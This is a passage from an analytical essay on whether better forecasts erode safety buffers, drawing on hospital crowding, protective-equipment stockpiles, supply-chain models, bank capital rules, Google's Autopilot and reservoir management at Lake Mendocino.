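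Several researchers have linked the strain to deaths. Kadri and colleagues studied about 144,000 Covid patients at 558 US hospitals from March to August 2020 and estimated that nearly a quarter of the deaths were potentially due to the surge in patients. In England, Wilde and colleagues found that Covid patients who entered intensive care when more than 85% of ventilator beds were full had 23% higher odds of dying than those who entered when 45–85% were full. If 40 in 100 patients died at the lower occupancy, about 45 in 100 would die at the higher one.

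Neither study can fully separate crowding from other causes. The busiest hospitals may also have admitted sicker patients, and many of them faced their worst weeks before doctors knew how best to treat the disease. But crowding could plausibly kill patients. Brett, a doctor writing about NHS capacity in a paper published by the UK government (2021), described how critical care "eventually unravels" when it runs close to its theoretical limit. Infections spread, exhausted staff fall ill, and patients have to move or receive care in unsuitable places.

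A somewhat larger buffer would probably have saved some lives, but the cuts that a better forecast might justify are small compared with the shock. In mid-April 2020, Covid patients occupied about 21% of beds in US hospitals. In the worked example, the forecast saves 9 of 211 beds, about 4%. Those 9 beds could matter a great deal at a hospital already close to its limit, but elsewhere the number of intensive care nurses mattered far more.

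### Masks and gowns

Unlike nursing shifts, masks and gowns are easy to store. Many hospitals nevertheless kept small stocks and relied on frequent deliveries, much like factories with just-in-time supply. The US survey from the spring and summer of 2020 shows how this worked out. Of 3,145 hospitals that reported on their supplies, 362 had none of at least one item for a day or more:

| Item | Hospitals with none in stock |
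|---|---|
| Eye protection | 125 |
| Single-use gowns | 103 |
| Ventilator supplies | 101 |
| N95 respirators (close-fitting filter masks) | 80 |
| Surgical masks | 64 |
| Gloves | 64 |

Ordinary stocks run out quickly when use surges. If staff suddenly use ten times as many gowns, a 30-day stock lasts three days. If a better forecast of ordinary use leads the hospital to hold only 25 days of stock, the gowns run out half a day sooner. A few more days of stock would hardly have helped, because every hospital was trying to buy the same items and deliveries took weeks or months.

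National stockpiles should cover this gap, but they were also too small. In March 2020, US officials said that the Strategic National Stockpile had about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a year of severe pandemic, or less than four days' supply. The government had handed out tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. Officials had an estimate of the need, so the shortage was not due to a lack of forecasts.

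England's stockpile of protective equipment held about two weeks' supply or less of most items. The government had designed it for influenza, and it contained no gowns. In June 2019 expert advisers recommended adding them, but the government had not bought any when the pandemic began. The gap resembles unknown model error because planners had prepared for a different disease, but the advisers had already identified part of the gap.

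Buying protective equipment during the crisis was very expensive. The English health department spent about £12.1 billion on it in 2020–21 and wrote off £8.7 billion of that, more than half because prices later fell. Even a large stock bought in calm years would probably have cost much less.

The United States then built a far larger reserve. By January 2022, its stockpile held more than 750 million N95 respirators, and the government offered 400 million of them to the public. Replacing stock as it ages remains difficult. Respirators have a shelf life of roughly five years, so many of those bought early in the pandemic have now expired.

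Hospitals can use older stock before it expires and replace it, but only as fast as they normally use supplies. If they use 20 million respirators a year and each keeps for five years, they can rotate a stock of at most 100 million without waste. A government that held 500 million would have to throw away about 80 million a year. It could instead pay manufacturers to keep spare production capacity for an emergency.

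## Why organisations trim buffers when predictions improve

Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan both learned to use their hospital beds more efficiently, and both filled much of the room they had gained with more patients. They could have kept more of it empty for a surge. People who expect better forecasts to erode buffers think that most organisations make the same choice. Their argument has four steps:

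1. A better forecast makes part of the buffer look unnecessary.
2. Managers use the gain to save money or do more work instead of keeping it as protection.
3. Competitors do the same, and none of them pays the full cost that a failure would impose on others.
4. The thinner buffers fail in a shock that the forecast did not cover.

The first step follows by arithmetic wherever a sizing rule contains σ. The next two depend on how people behave, and the evidence for them is uneven.

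### The law of stretched systems

The second step is called the law of stretched systems. Researchers usually credit it to Larry Hirschhorn, who studied how organisations work. According to this law, people run every system close to capacity and use any improvement to work faster or do more. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations cope with surprises, has done much to spread the idea. In a 2025 podcast interview, Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, he said that leaders who gain a new technology rarely use it to lighten the workload or create a safe buffer.

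Organisations can overlook what they lose when they trim buffers because "resilience" has several meanings. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, notes that some people use the word for the ability to recover from a disruption and others for the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances. Woods uses it for the capacity to adapt and keep working when challenged. A better forecast can help an organisation absorb ordinary errors while managers use up the spare staff and time the organisation would need to adapt to a surprise.

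The "law" is a generalisation from experience. It gives no rate at which organisations use up their gains, and there are exceptions. For example, after a disastrous shortage, ERCOT increased its reserve in the same years that it worked on its demand forecasts.

### Competition and the critical level of stock

Competition could make the tendency stronger, because a firm that keeps more stock than its rivals has higher costs. Martin, Moran, Panja and Bouchaud explore where this might lead in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*. In most of their simulations, each firm buys inputs from six others and can't replace one input with another, so the scarcest input limits its production. Each firm places orders by a simple rule:

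order = (κ + 1) × inputs needed for planned production − stock on hand

Here κ is the buffer. A firm with κ = 2 aims to hold enough stock to keep producing for three periods if deliveries stop. Random shocks change each firm's productivity independently. A firm that produces too little delivers less to its customers, which may then have to cut their own production.

In the simulations, output fluctuates around its normal level when inventories are above a critical level, which depends on the size of the shocks. With less inventory than that, a large economy almost certainly collapses at some point, and every firm's output falls almost to zero and never recovers. No real economy collapses this completely, partly because real firms can raise prices or redesign their products.

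The economy becomes more volatile as the typical size of shocks, s, approaches the largest size it can withstand, s_c. The network amplifies volatility roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √(s_c − s), so volatility doubles when the remaining margin, s_c − s, shrinks to a quarter of its previous size.

For goods that spoil quickly, Martin and colleagues derive a formula for this limit:

s_c = ln(b) ÷ (2 × √ln K)

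K is the number of suppliers per firm, and b is the stock left after spoilage, measured in periods of normal use. With six suppliers per firm, cutting b by 25%, from 2 to 1.5, lowers the largest shock the economy can withstand (s_c) by more than 40%, from about 0.26 to 0.15. If actual shocks have a size of 0.2, this cut makes a stable economy fragile.

More stock isn't always safer, though. With the settings used in the main simulations, a buffer of more than about five periods can make production and orders oscillate even without shocks, because firms react too strongly to small changes. Firms can also protect themselves by changing suppliers. The risk of collapse disappears if each critical input has enough alternative suppliers and firms can switch before the shortage spreads. Many French importers switched in time in 2020, but car makers could not do so for chips.

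Martin and colleagues choose the buffer themselves and leave out the cost of holding it, so no firm in their model decides to trim. The model therefore doesn't show that firms will drift towards the limit, though they argue separately that competition would push firms in that direction. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, compares this drift with self-organised criticality, in which a system moves by itself to the edge of instability, as a growing sandpile does before an avalanche. But Bouchaud calls such models plausible scenarios and says there is "no smoking gun" in the data.

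However, firms that see more frequent shortages as they approach the limit have a reason to rebuild their stocks. The ratio of inventories to sales in the United States has shown no clear downward trend since the mid-2000s, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift towards smaller buffers.

That warning may not appear when a better forecast causes the cut, because ordinary shortages don't become more frequent.

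### Who pays when a buffer fails

A firm pays for its whole buffer, but its customers and their customers bear part of the cost when the buffer fails. Suppose a spare unit costs a firm $1, while a missing unit costs the firm $9 and its customers another $90. Under the baker's formula, the firm should aim for 90% coverage if it counts only its own losses and 99% if it also counts its customers'.

| Losses counted | Buffer, σ = 100 | Buffer, σ = 70 | Chance of holding against a 200-unit shock |
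|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | 128 | 90 | falls from 24% to 6% |
| Everyone's | 233 | 163 | falls from 63% to 30% |

A firm that doesn't pay for its customers' losses holds too small a buffer, with or without the better forecast. Making firms pay for those losses would lead them to hold more, but they would still trim their buffers as forecasts improved.

Grid operators usually have no direct competitors, but regulators press them to keep costs down, as Belgium's regulator did in 2021. Banks don't bear the full social cost of the risks they take, which is one of the main reasons for regulating them. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government bailout prevent panics, but they also encourage banks to take more risk than is good for the economy.

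### German banks and their own risk models

A bank's buffer is its capital, the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the Basel II international rules, which took effect in 2007, banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A loan to a borrower with a lower predicted probability of default required less capital.

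Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new method, but they made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to it one group at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years each bank could have loans under both sets of rules. The banks estimated default probabilities for loans under both sets, but the estimates affected required capital only for the loans they had moved.

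| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital set by the bank's model | Capital set by standard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans under the banks' models were predicted to default less often and had lower risk weights, meaning that a smaller share of each loan counted when the bank calculated its required capital. Yet more of these loans defaulted. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for them by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

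The two groups might contain different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's required capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

Poor modelling alone can't easily explain the gap, because the models that supervisors had approved were better at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still get the level of risk wrong. If two groups default at rates of 1% and 5%, a model that predicts 0.5% and 2.5% ranks them correctly but underestimates both rates by half. The recession can't explain the gap either, because the banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or too high, and the gap persisted during the recovery.

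The pattern fits the banks' incentives better. They underestimated risk most for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risk than other banks did for the same company. The higher interest rates suggest the banks knew these loans were risky.

Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules, so the error doesn't mean that staff simply falsified the figures. But in 2010, the banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans they had made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

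The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which broadly fits the law of stretched systems. But their capital requirements fell much further than regulators had intended because predicted risk was too low, not because forecast errors had shrunk, so the case doesn't cleanly show better forecasting eroding a buffer. The study also doesn't trace any bank failure to the missing capital.

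A similar problem could arise wherever the people who produce a forecast benefit from a smaller buffer. Supervisors can respond by requiring extra capital. *Severity over quantity*, by Beyer and Kund, examines these requirements for banks whose models may underestimate risk.

### Google halves its unused memory

Google's Autopilot is a clearer example of prediction replacing slack, because much of the harm from a wrong prediction falls on Google itself. Engineers at Google run programs, or jobs, on shared computers, and each job has a limit on how much memory it can use. The system may shut down parts of a job that exceeds its limit, so engineers who set the limit themselves tend to ask for far more memory than the job needs. Autopilot instead sets the limit automatically from the job's past use.

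*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to set a job's limit. The simpler version takes a high percentile or the peak of recent use and adds a safety margin of 10–15%. The machine-learning version tests many possible limits against the job's history. It penalises each one for the times when use exceeded the limit, for the times when memory sat idle, and for changing the limit. It then chooses the limit with the lowest total penalty and adds a margin.

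The comparison covered 5,000 jobs of each kind over a month. Engineers could choose a hard limit, which shuts down a task as soon as it exceeds the limit, or a soft limit, which shuts it down only if the computer is also running out of memory.

| Who set the limit | Average share of memory unused | Days on which failures seriously affected a job |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, hard limit | 60% | 807 |
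| Engineers, soft limit | 46% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple version | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 98 |

The machine-learning version of Autopilot left at most half as much memory unused as the engineers' limits did, and serious failures were roughly 90% less frequent. Both could improve because the engineers had often put large buffers on jobs that didn't need them. Engineers changed only 334 limits in a month across 10,000 jobs, while Autopilot changed them a few hundred times as often, so it could reallocate memory as each job's needs changed.

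Google didn't assign the jobs at random, and engineers may have kept manual limits for the jobs that Autopilot handled badly. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. Unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of days with a memory failure, added up across the jobs, fell from 348 to 48 a month. This comparison includes only successful switches, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such large changes.

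The results mostly cover ordinary failures. A job that normally needs 100 units of memory would have a limit of about 185 with 46% slack, but only about 130 with 23%. If its use suddenly jumped to 150, it would exceed the smaller limit until Autopilot raised the limit. An earlier jump may not have kept the limit high, because the simpler version of Autopilot halves the weight given to past memory use every 48 hours for most large jobs. A spike from a month ago therefore counts for almost nothing.

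Google can accept that risk because it has other buffers. If one task fails, others take over its work, and if a whole cluster of computers fails, Google can send the traffic to clusters elsewhere. Engineers can also ask for higher limits that don't depend on a job's recent use, so that the job can take over another cluster's load at once. The study doesn't cover a shock that hits many clusters together.

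For the 500 jobs that switched, unused memory shrank from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Memory reserved for one important job is unavailable to another, so Google could have improved its protection by keeping even a tenth of the freed machines as a shared reserve. Rzadca and colleagues don't mention such a reserve. They describe the benefit as more capacity and "a reduced rate of future infrastructure expansion". In later work listed on Rzadca's Google Research page, researchers predicted the peak use of whole machines and used the predictions to promise 10–16% more of their processing capacity to jobs. Both uses fit the law of stretched systems.

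Autopilot therefore offers good evidence that organisations use better predictions to cut slack, but none that the cuts have made a rare shock worse.

### Time to act and hidden faults

Better predictions can also protect a system in ways that a larger buffer can't, such as by giving people time to respond. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job with a manual limit that began to use more and more memory after an update. Alarms went off at about 17:30, but the on-call engineer didn't raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it automatically, giving the engineers time to find the fault and undo the update before anything failed. Grid operators similarly gained time by scheduling extra plants ahead of the winter storms.

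Forecasts can also free resources for riskier periods, as Elia's daily sizing does, and a smaller buffer can expose problems that a larger one hides. One team at Google blamed Autopilot when its job kept running out of memory. A few weeks later, the team found a rare programming error that the old, generous limit had hidden. Shrinking a buffer to find faults makes sense when a failure does little harm and is easy to reverse, but it would be too dangerous as a way to find out which power plants freeze in cold weather.

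### How people respond to weather forecasts

Ordinary people also use forecasts to decide how much to protect themselves. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) combined records of all deaths in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with official day-ahead temperature forecasts. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the heat or cold.

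When the forecast was for extreme heat (a 24-hour average above 30°C), each degree it was too low led to about 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about 3% of the deaths on a normal day. Forecasts that were too high had no clear effect, so exaggerating the heat wouldn't have saved lives. In freezing weather, deaths increased when the forecast was too warm.

On very hot days, a forecast one degree higher led people to spend about 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on work and household tasks, and home electricity use rose by 0.14%. The effect on deaths remained when Shrader and colleagues accounted for humidity and official heat warnings.

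Whether greater accuracy saves lives depends on the shape of the relationship between errors and deaths:

average deaths ≈ deaths with a perfect forecast + ½ × curvature × variance of the errors

If errors in one direction cause as many deaths as errors in the other prevent, the curvature is zero and accuracy doesn't change average deaths. Here, forecasts that were too mild increased deaths and forecasts that were too extreme prevented none, so the curvature is positive. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 lives a year.

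This is strong evidence that forecasts can protect people, but it also shows how relying on them can cause harm. A person who trusts a forecast that is too mild takes fewer precautions, and those precautions are a buffer. Forecasts also seemed to have a weaker effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, although these estimates are noisy. People may therefore rely on forecasts more as accuracy improves.

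Better forecasts can save lives overall but make a rare large error deadlier if people rely on them more. Suppose errors on very hot days are equally likely to be one degree too high or too low. At 0.073 deaths per degree, they cause an average of 0.037 extra deaths per 100,000 people. If the errors halve and people rely on the forecast 50% more, the average falls to 0.027. But on a rare day when the forecast is four degrees too low, the extra deaths rise from 0.29 to 0.44.

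Shrader and colleagues leave out this change in reliance when they estimate the lives saved, arguing that it matters little when forecasts are already good. That is reasonable for the small errors that occur on most days. They also capped the most extreme 1% of errors to keep a few unusual days from distorting the results, so the study provides little evidence about the largest errors.

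## How much buffer to hold against errors no record shows

An organisation can use a better forecast without giving up its protection against unrecorded shocks if it calculates the buffer in two parts:

buffer = estimated part + fixed part

The estimated part of the buffer, z × σ × √L, covers errors like those in the forecast's record and should shrink when the forecast improves. The fixed part covers unknown model error. Planners may change it when they learn something about rare shocks, but not just because σ has fallen.

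With a 99% target, cutting σ from 100 to 70 lowers the estimated part of the buffer from 233 to 163. If the organisation holds only this part, its chance of withstanding a 200-unit shock falls from 63% to 30%. If it also holds a fixed part of 150, the chance falls only from 97% to 95%, and it still holds 70 fewer units than before.

A fixed part of 60 units would restore the original 63%. The total would then be 223 units, so the better forecast would free 10 units instead of 70. But nobody chose that 63% deliberately, so it is a poor guide to how large the fixed part should be.

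### Rules for any pattern of errors

One approach is to drop the assumption that errors follow a normal curve and prepare for the worst pattern with the same σ. Herbert Scarf did this in 1958 for the baker's problem of how much to order before knowing demand. Let d be the cost of a leftover unit, m the cost of a missing one and b the buffer. Average leftovers equal b plus the average shortage, so

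average cost = d × b + (m + d) × average shortage

For a given σ, the average shortage can't exceed ½ × (√(σ² + b²) − b). *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates Scarf's calculation, which puts this limit into the cost formula and finds the b that makes the worst-case cost as low as possible:

b = ½ × σ × (√(m/d) − √(d/m))

A 99% target means that m is 99 times d, so b = 4.92σ, or about 345 units when σ = 70. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) explains that the worst case is a two-point distribution. Here, demand would be 7 units below the forecast 99% of the time and 696 above it the other 1%. Scarf's buffer would be about 350 units short on those days, because the rule limits average cost and doesn't guarantee 99% coverage.

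Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, whatever the distribution, the chance of an error at least q away from the average, in either direction, is at most σ²/q². If errors are symmetric, the chance of an error that large on the side that causes a shortage is at most half that, or σ²/(2q²). Setting this bound equal to 1% gives q = σ ÷ √0.02, which is 7.07σ, or 495 units.

Other assumptions give other multiples. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability in one tail of any distribution, symmetric or not. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) gives a tighter limit for distributions with a single peak.

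| Assumption about the errors | Multiple of σ | Buffer, σ = 100 | Buffer, σ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 2.33 | 233 | 163 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.71 | 471 | 330 |
| Any shape, lowest worst-case cost (Scarf) | 4.92 | 492 | 345 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 659 | 461 |
| Symmetric | 7.07 | 707 | 495 |
| Any shape, guaranteed coverage (Cantelli) | 9.95 | 995 | 696 |

All of these buffers shrink by 30% when σ falls by 30%. They protect against misjudging the shape of the error distribution, but they still require an accurate estimate of σ. Suppose a 1,000-unit shock arrives in 2% of periods. A record of 50 periods has a 36% chance of containing no such shock, and a planner with that record would estimate σ at 70 when its true value is about 157. Even the 696-unit buffer would then fail twice as often as intended.

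Worst-case rules can also lead a seller to hold less when uncertainty increases. In *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025), the best order is zero if demand is uncertain enough, because in the seller's worst case nobody buys. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) examines a seller who knows the average demand, the average size of the errors and the highest possible demand. With a 99% target and errors averaging 56 units, the cautious seller stocks no more than average demand once demand could exceed the average by more than 2,800 units. For a given average error, larger surges must be rarer, and beyond that point they are too rare to be worth stocking for, a result that is easier for a shop to accept than for a hospital.

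### The Basel multiplier of three

The Basle (now Basel) Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has used a multiple of this kind. Under its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), banks could use their own models to calculate value-at-risk, the loss that their trading positions should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. They then had to hold capital of at least three times their average value-at-risk over the previous 60 business days.

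In 1997, Gerhard Stahl offered a justification for multiplying a bank's value-at-risk by three. For a 1% risk, value-at-risk is 2.33σ if the bank assumes a normal curve. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is at most 7.07σ for any symmetric distribution with the same σ. That limit is about 3.04 times the normal figure, so multiplying by three is almost enough. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) presents the argument without assuming symmetry. The ratio is then about 4.3 for a 1% risk and 2.7 for a 5% risk, which roughly matches the range of three to four that supervisors could impose.

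Mercadier and Strobel argue that a multiplier between two and three might be enough if the distribution of losses has a single peak. They compared their limit with the returns of 1,748 companies' shares more than 20 million times, and the 1% worst return never exceeded it. But they calculated σ from the same days as the returns, so a crash raised the limit as well as the loss. The test supports their assumption about the shape of past returns, but it can't show whether a σ calculated before a crash would have given a bank a large enough buffer.

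The committee's broader reasons for the factor were that large price movements are more common than they would be under a normal curve, that the past is not always a good guide to the future, and that models can't adequately capture exceptional events. Some banks replied that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. An article in GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* defended the factor as a cushion against rare events that neither banks nor supervisors had to model.

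However, this cushion shrinks whenever the model's estimate of risk does. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, objected that the rules might encourage banks to underestimate risk. Each euro cut from the value-at-risk estimate lowers required capital by three euros. Supervisors could raise the multiplier to four if a model performed badly, but a bank that understated its risk by more than 25% would still need less capital than an honest bank with a multiplier of three. The German banks' optimistic default estimates suggest this concern is realistic. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) add that risk estimates from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that banks can easily understate value-at-risk without breaking the rules.

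A large multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a large buffer. The Basle Committee (1996) estimated that banks using their own models would generally need less capital than under the standard method, even after multiplying the models' results by three. Later Basel rules replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases (*Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, 2018). Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses, but banks still have to estimate it with a model.

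### The chance that the model is wrong

The formula from Ord and colleagues addresses model error directly. Suppose a planner has calculated a 0.1% risk of running out. If there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong, and the buffer would then fail 25% of the time, the true risk is

0.1% × 98% + 25% × 2% ≈ 0.6%

About five sixths of this total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the calculated risk were zero and the other two figures stayed the same, the total would still be 0.5%.

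To reduce the total risk much further, the planner has to make the model more reliable or hold enough buffer to survive some of its errors. If each extra 100 units halves the failure rate when the model is wrong, adding 200 units would lower that rate from 25% to about 6% and the total risk to about 0.13%.

Choosing the 2% is difficult. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately, and that the calculation is correct. If those are 99.5%, 99% and 99.5%, multiplying them gives a 98% chance that all three hold, which leaves 2% for error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8.

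Published error rates give only a rough idea of the right figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the top journals do. They also cite a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits that found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets. Many such mistakes are harmless, and none of these papers or spreadsheets is much like a reserve calculation. A planner could defend a wide range of answers:

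| Chance the model is wrong | Fails 10% of the time if wrong | Fails 25% | Fails 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.10% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 2.59% | 5.09% |

A second model helps if its errors are independent of the first model's. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time. A planner who always held the larger of the two models' buffers would face a total risk of at most about 0.11%. But models that share data or assumptions can fail together, as AI weather models tend to do on record-breaking days.

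*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argues that when people can't avoid making a choice, they have to use such rough probabilities, even if some would prefer not to. Holding no fixed part of the buffer is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is small enough.

The same essay considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection, that anyone could demand unlimited precautions by describing a large enough disaster. One answer, from Ord and colleagues, is that if an action has no plausible way of causing a disaster, avoiding it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. This is less helpful for buffers, because extra stock is far more likely to reduce the harm from a shock than to increase it, so the limit on a buffer has to come from its cost.

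### What one more unit is worth

Let h be the yearly cost of holding one more unit, ε the yearly chance of an unmodelled shock, and V the loss for each unit short. The extra unit prevents a loss only if a shock occurs and is larger than the buffer already held. A planner should therefore keep adding units until

h = ε × P(shock exceeds the buffer) × V

For simplicity, suppose the estimated part covers ordinary errors and only the fixed part is available for the shock. If V = 500h and ε = 1/50, units are worth adding until only 10% of shocks exceed the fixed part. If ε = 1/500, the first unit only breaks even, so there is no reason to hold any.

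To turn these percentages into units, the planner also has to guess how large the shocks are. The last two columns below use two different guesses. Shocks average 250 units in both, but their sizes follow an exponential distribution in the first, and very large shocks are more common in the second.

| Yearly chance of a shock (ε) | Share of shocks to cover | Fixed part, exponential sizes | Fixed part, more very large shocks |
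|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 98% | 978 | 1,518 |
| 1/20 | 96% | 805 | 1,000 |
| 1/50 | 90% | 576 | 541 |
| 1/100 | 80% | 402 | 309 |
| 1/200 | 60% | 229 | 145 |
| 1/500 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The buffer against these errors could range from nothing to several times the estimated part of 163, and past data can't narrow that range much. The chance of thirty years without a shock is 55% if ε = 1/50 and 94% if ε = 1/500. A planner who began with even odds between the two values would still give ε = 1/50 a 37% chance after thirty such years.

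Underestimating ε costs more here than overestimating it, though. With exponential sizes, holding 576 units when ε is really 1/500 costs 351h a year more than necessary, while holding nothing when ε is really 1/50 costs an average of 1,674h a year more than necessary. If both values seem equally likely, the best choice is to use their average, 0.011, which gives a fixed part of about 426 units. Proportionally, that average is much closer to 1/50 than to 1/500, so the more dangerous value has most of the influence on the buffer.

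The formula doesn't contain σ, so a smaller forecast error is no reason to reduce the fixed part. A better forecast would justify a reduction if it also made the shock less harmful, for example by giving several days' warning of a storm that used to arrive without any.

### Rules that avoid probabilities

The simplest way to avoid guessing ε is to choose a stress scenario and hold enough buffer to survive it. The amount needed can vary greatly with the scenario. In *Resilience metrics to guide back-up investments in the power system*, Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria (2026) modelled a European power system with no net carbon emissions and found the cheapest design for the weather of each of 80 past years. The design needed almost no emergency back-up for the winter of 2019–20, but 77 GW for 1965–66.

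The most extreme short event in the weather record came in January 1966, but 1941–42, 1962–63 and 1984–85 were harder over the whole year. A planner who picked a scenario by its annual cost could miss the week that required the most back-up. The record also doesn't cover cyberattacks or wars.

Paying for the back-up is also difficult, because it ran at only about 4% of its capacity over an average year. When Grochowicz and colleagues let existing gas plants serve as the back-up, the plants failed to recover their capital costs in any of the 80 years. A private company would have little reason to keep them without a subsidy or a contract that paid it to keep them available.

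Scenarios have an advantage over a probability distribution because they can include the circumstances of a loss. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* points out that a distribution may not distinguish a huge loss during a financial crisis from an equally large and equally likely loss in normal times. The loss in a crisis is more dangerous because help is harder to find. But a scenario includes such circumstances only if its designers think of them.

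Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, tests several plans in hundreds or thousands of simulated scenarios instead of one. Analysts find the conditions in which each plan does badly and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most scenarios. In the example with exponential shock sizes, holding 576 units is cheaper than holding nothing whenever ε is above about 1/195. Managers may find it easier to agree on whether the probability of a shock is above that threshold than on its exact value. But analysts still have to choose which conditions to simulate, and people still have to judge which failures are plausible enough to matter. The simulations can be expensive for a small organisation.

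Info-gap analysis, devised by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before the plan fails. If the best guess for the shock is 250 units, a fixed part of 375 survives a shock 50% larger than expected, and a fixed part of 500 survives one twice as large. Each further 50% means holding another 125 units every year. The method makes this trade-off clear but gives no reason to choose a particular size. Critics also object that it examines shocks close to a best guess that may be very poor. If the real shock is 1,000 units, fixed parts of 375 and 500 are both far too small.

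A hard floor is easier to apply. Under Basel's output floor, agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must base its capital requirement on total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the requirement is €100 million under the standard method and €60 million under the bank's model, the bank needs €72.5 million. It still needs €72.5 million if an improved model lowers its own figure to €50 million.

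The exact percentage is hard to justify, and a floor at that level may not catch every optimistic model. The German banks' models, for example, gave average risk weights only about 20% below those on their other loans. A floor can also encourage risk-taking. Once it applies, a bank can't reduce its capital requirement by choosing safer loans among those the standard method treats as equally risky, so it may prefer the riskier ones, which pay more interest.

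Floors can also weaken over time. In 1996, the Basle Committee let banks model the risks of individual securities, but set a floor of 50% of the standard charge because it doubted that the models captured defaults and other sudden events. The Basle Committee (1997) described a different safeguard, a multiplier of four that would fall to three once a bank showed that its model captured those risks. The multiplier rewards better models, but it depends on supervisors recognising what a model has left out. A floor based on a physical fact, such as the size of the largest power plant, is less arbitrary, but it covers only one kind of failure.

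### A limit on forecasts at Lake Mendocino

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the dam at Lake Mendocino in northern California, keeps part of the reservoir empty in winter as a buffer against floods. The lake can hold 116,500 acre-feet below the spillway (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), and under the old rules the Corps lowered it to 68,400 for the winter. If a storm raised the lake above that level, operators released the extra water as soon as they safely could, even when the forecast was dry. Much of it then flowed to the sea before a dry summer.

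Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, tested four ways to use forecasts instead. Three used a set of forecasts of river flow over the next 15 days. Operators could keep extra water unless too many of those forecasts showed the lake rising above 111,000 acre-feet, and could lower the lake below its usual level before a major storm. One design had no other limit on the extra water, while the rest also limited it to about 11,000–12,000 acre-feet in midwinter.

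| Design | Extra water stored on 10 May (median) | Peak spillway flow, 200-year flood | Peak spillway flow, 500-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day forecasts, no midwinter limit | +27% | −60% | −28% |
| 15-day forecasts, limit | +15% | −78% | −55% |
| Same, with earlier spring refilling | +20% | −79% | −56% |
| Five-day forecast, limit | +18% | −59% | −30% |

All four designs stored more water and reduced spills compared with the old rules. With the 15-day forecasts, the designs with a limit reduced spills most in the rarest floods, probably because the lake was lower when the storm began. The Corps did not consider the design without a limit viable, and Jasperse and colleagues recommended the one with a limit and earlier refilling.

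The limit was also cheap. Jasperse and colleagues estimated the benefits of the recommended design at $9.4 million a year, compared with $9.9 million without a limit. The limit would make up that $0.5 million annual difference if it prevented a $25 million loss once every 50 years.

The simulations of the rarest floods were made by scaling up four past storms together with their forecasts, so they are weak evidence about a record storm that the forecasts miss. Such a miss is a real danger. In February 2019, forecasters did not foresee that a storm would stall over the river basin, and operators had less warning than usual, though they still managed the lake safely.

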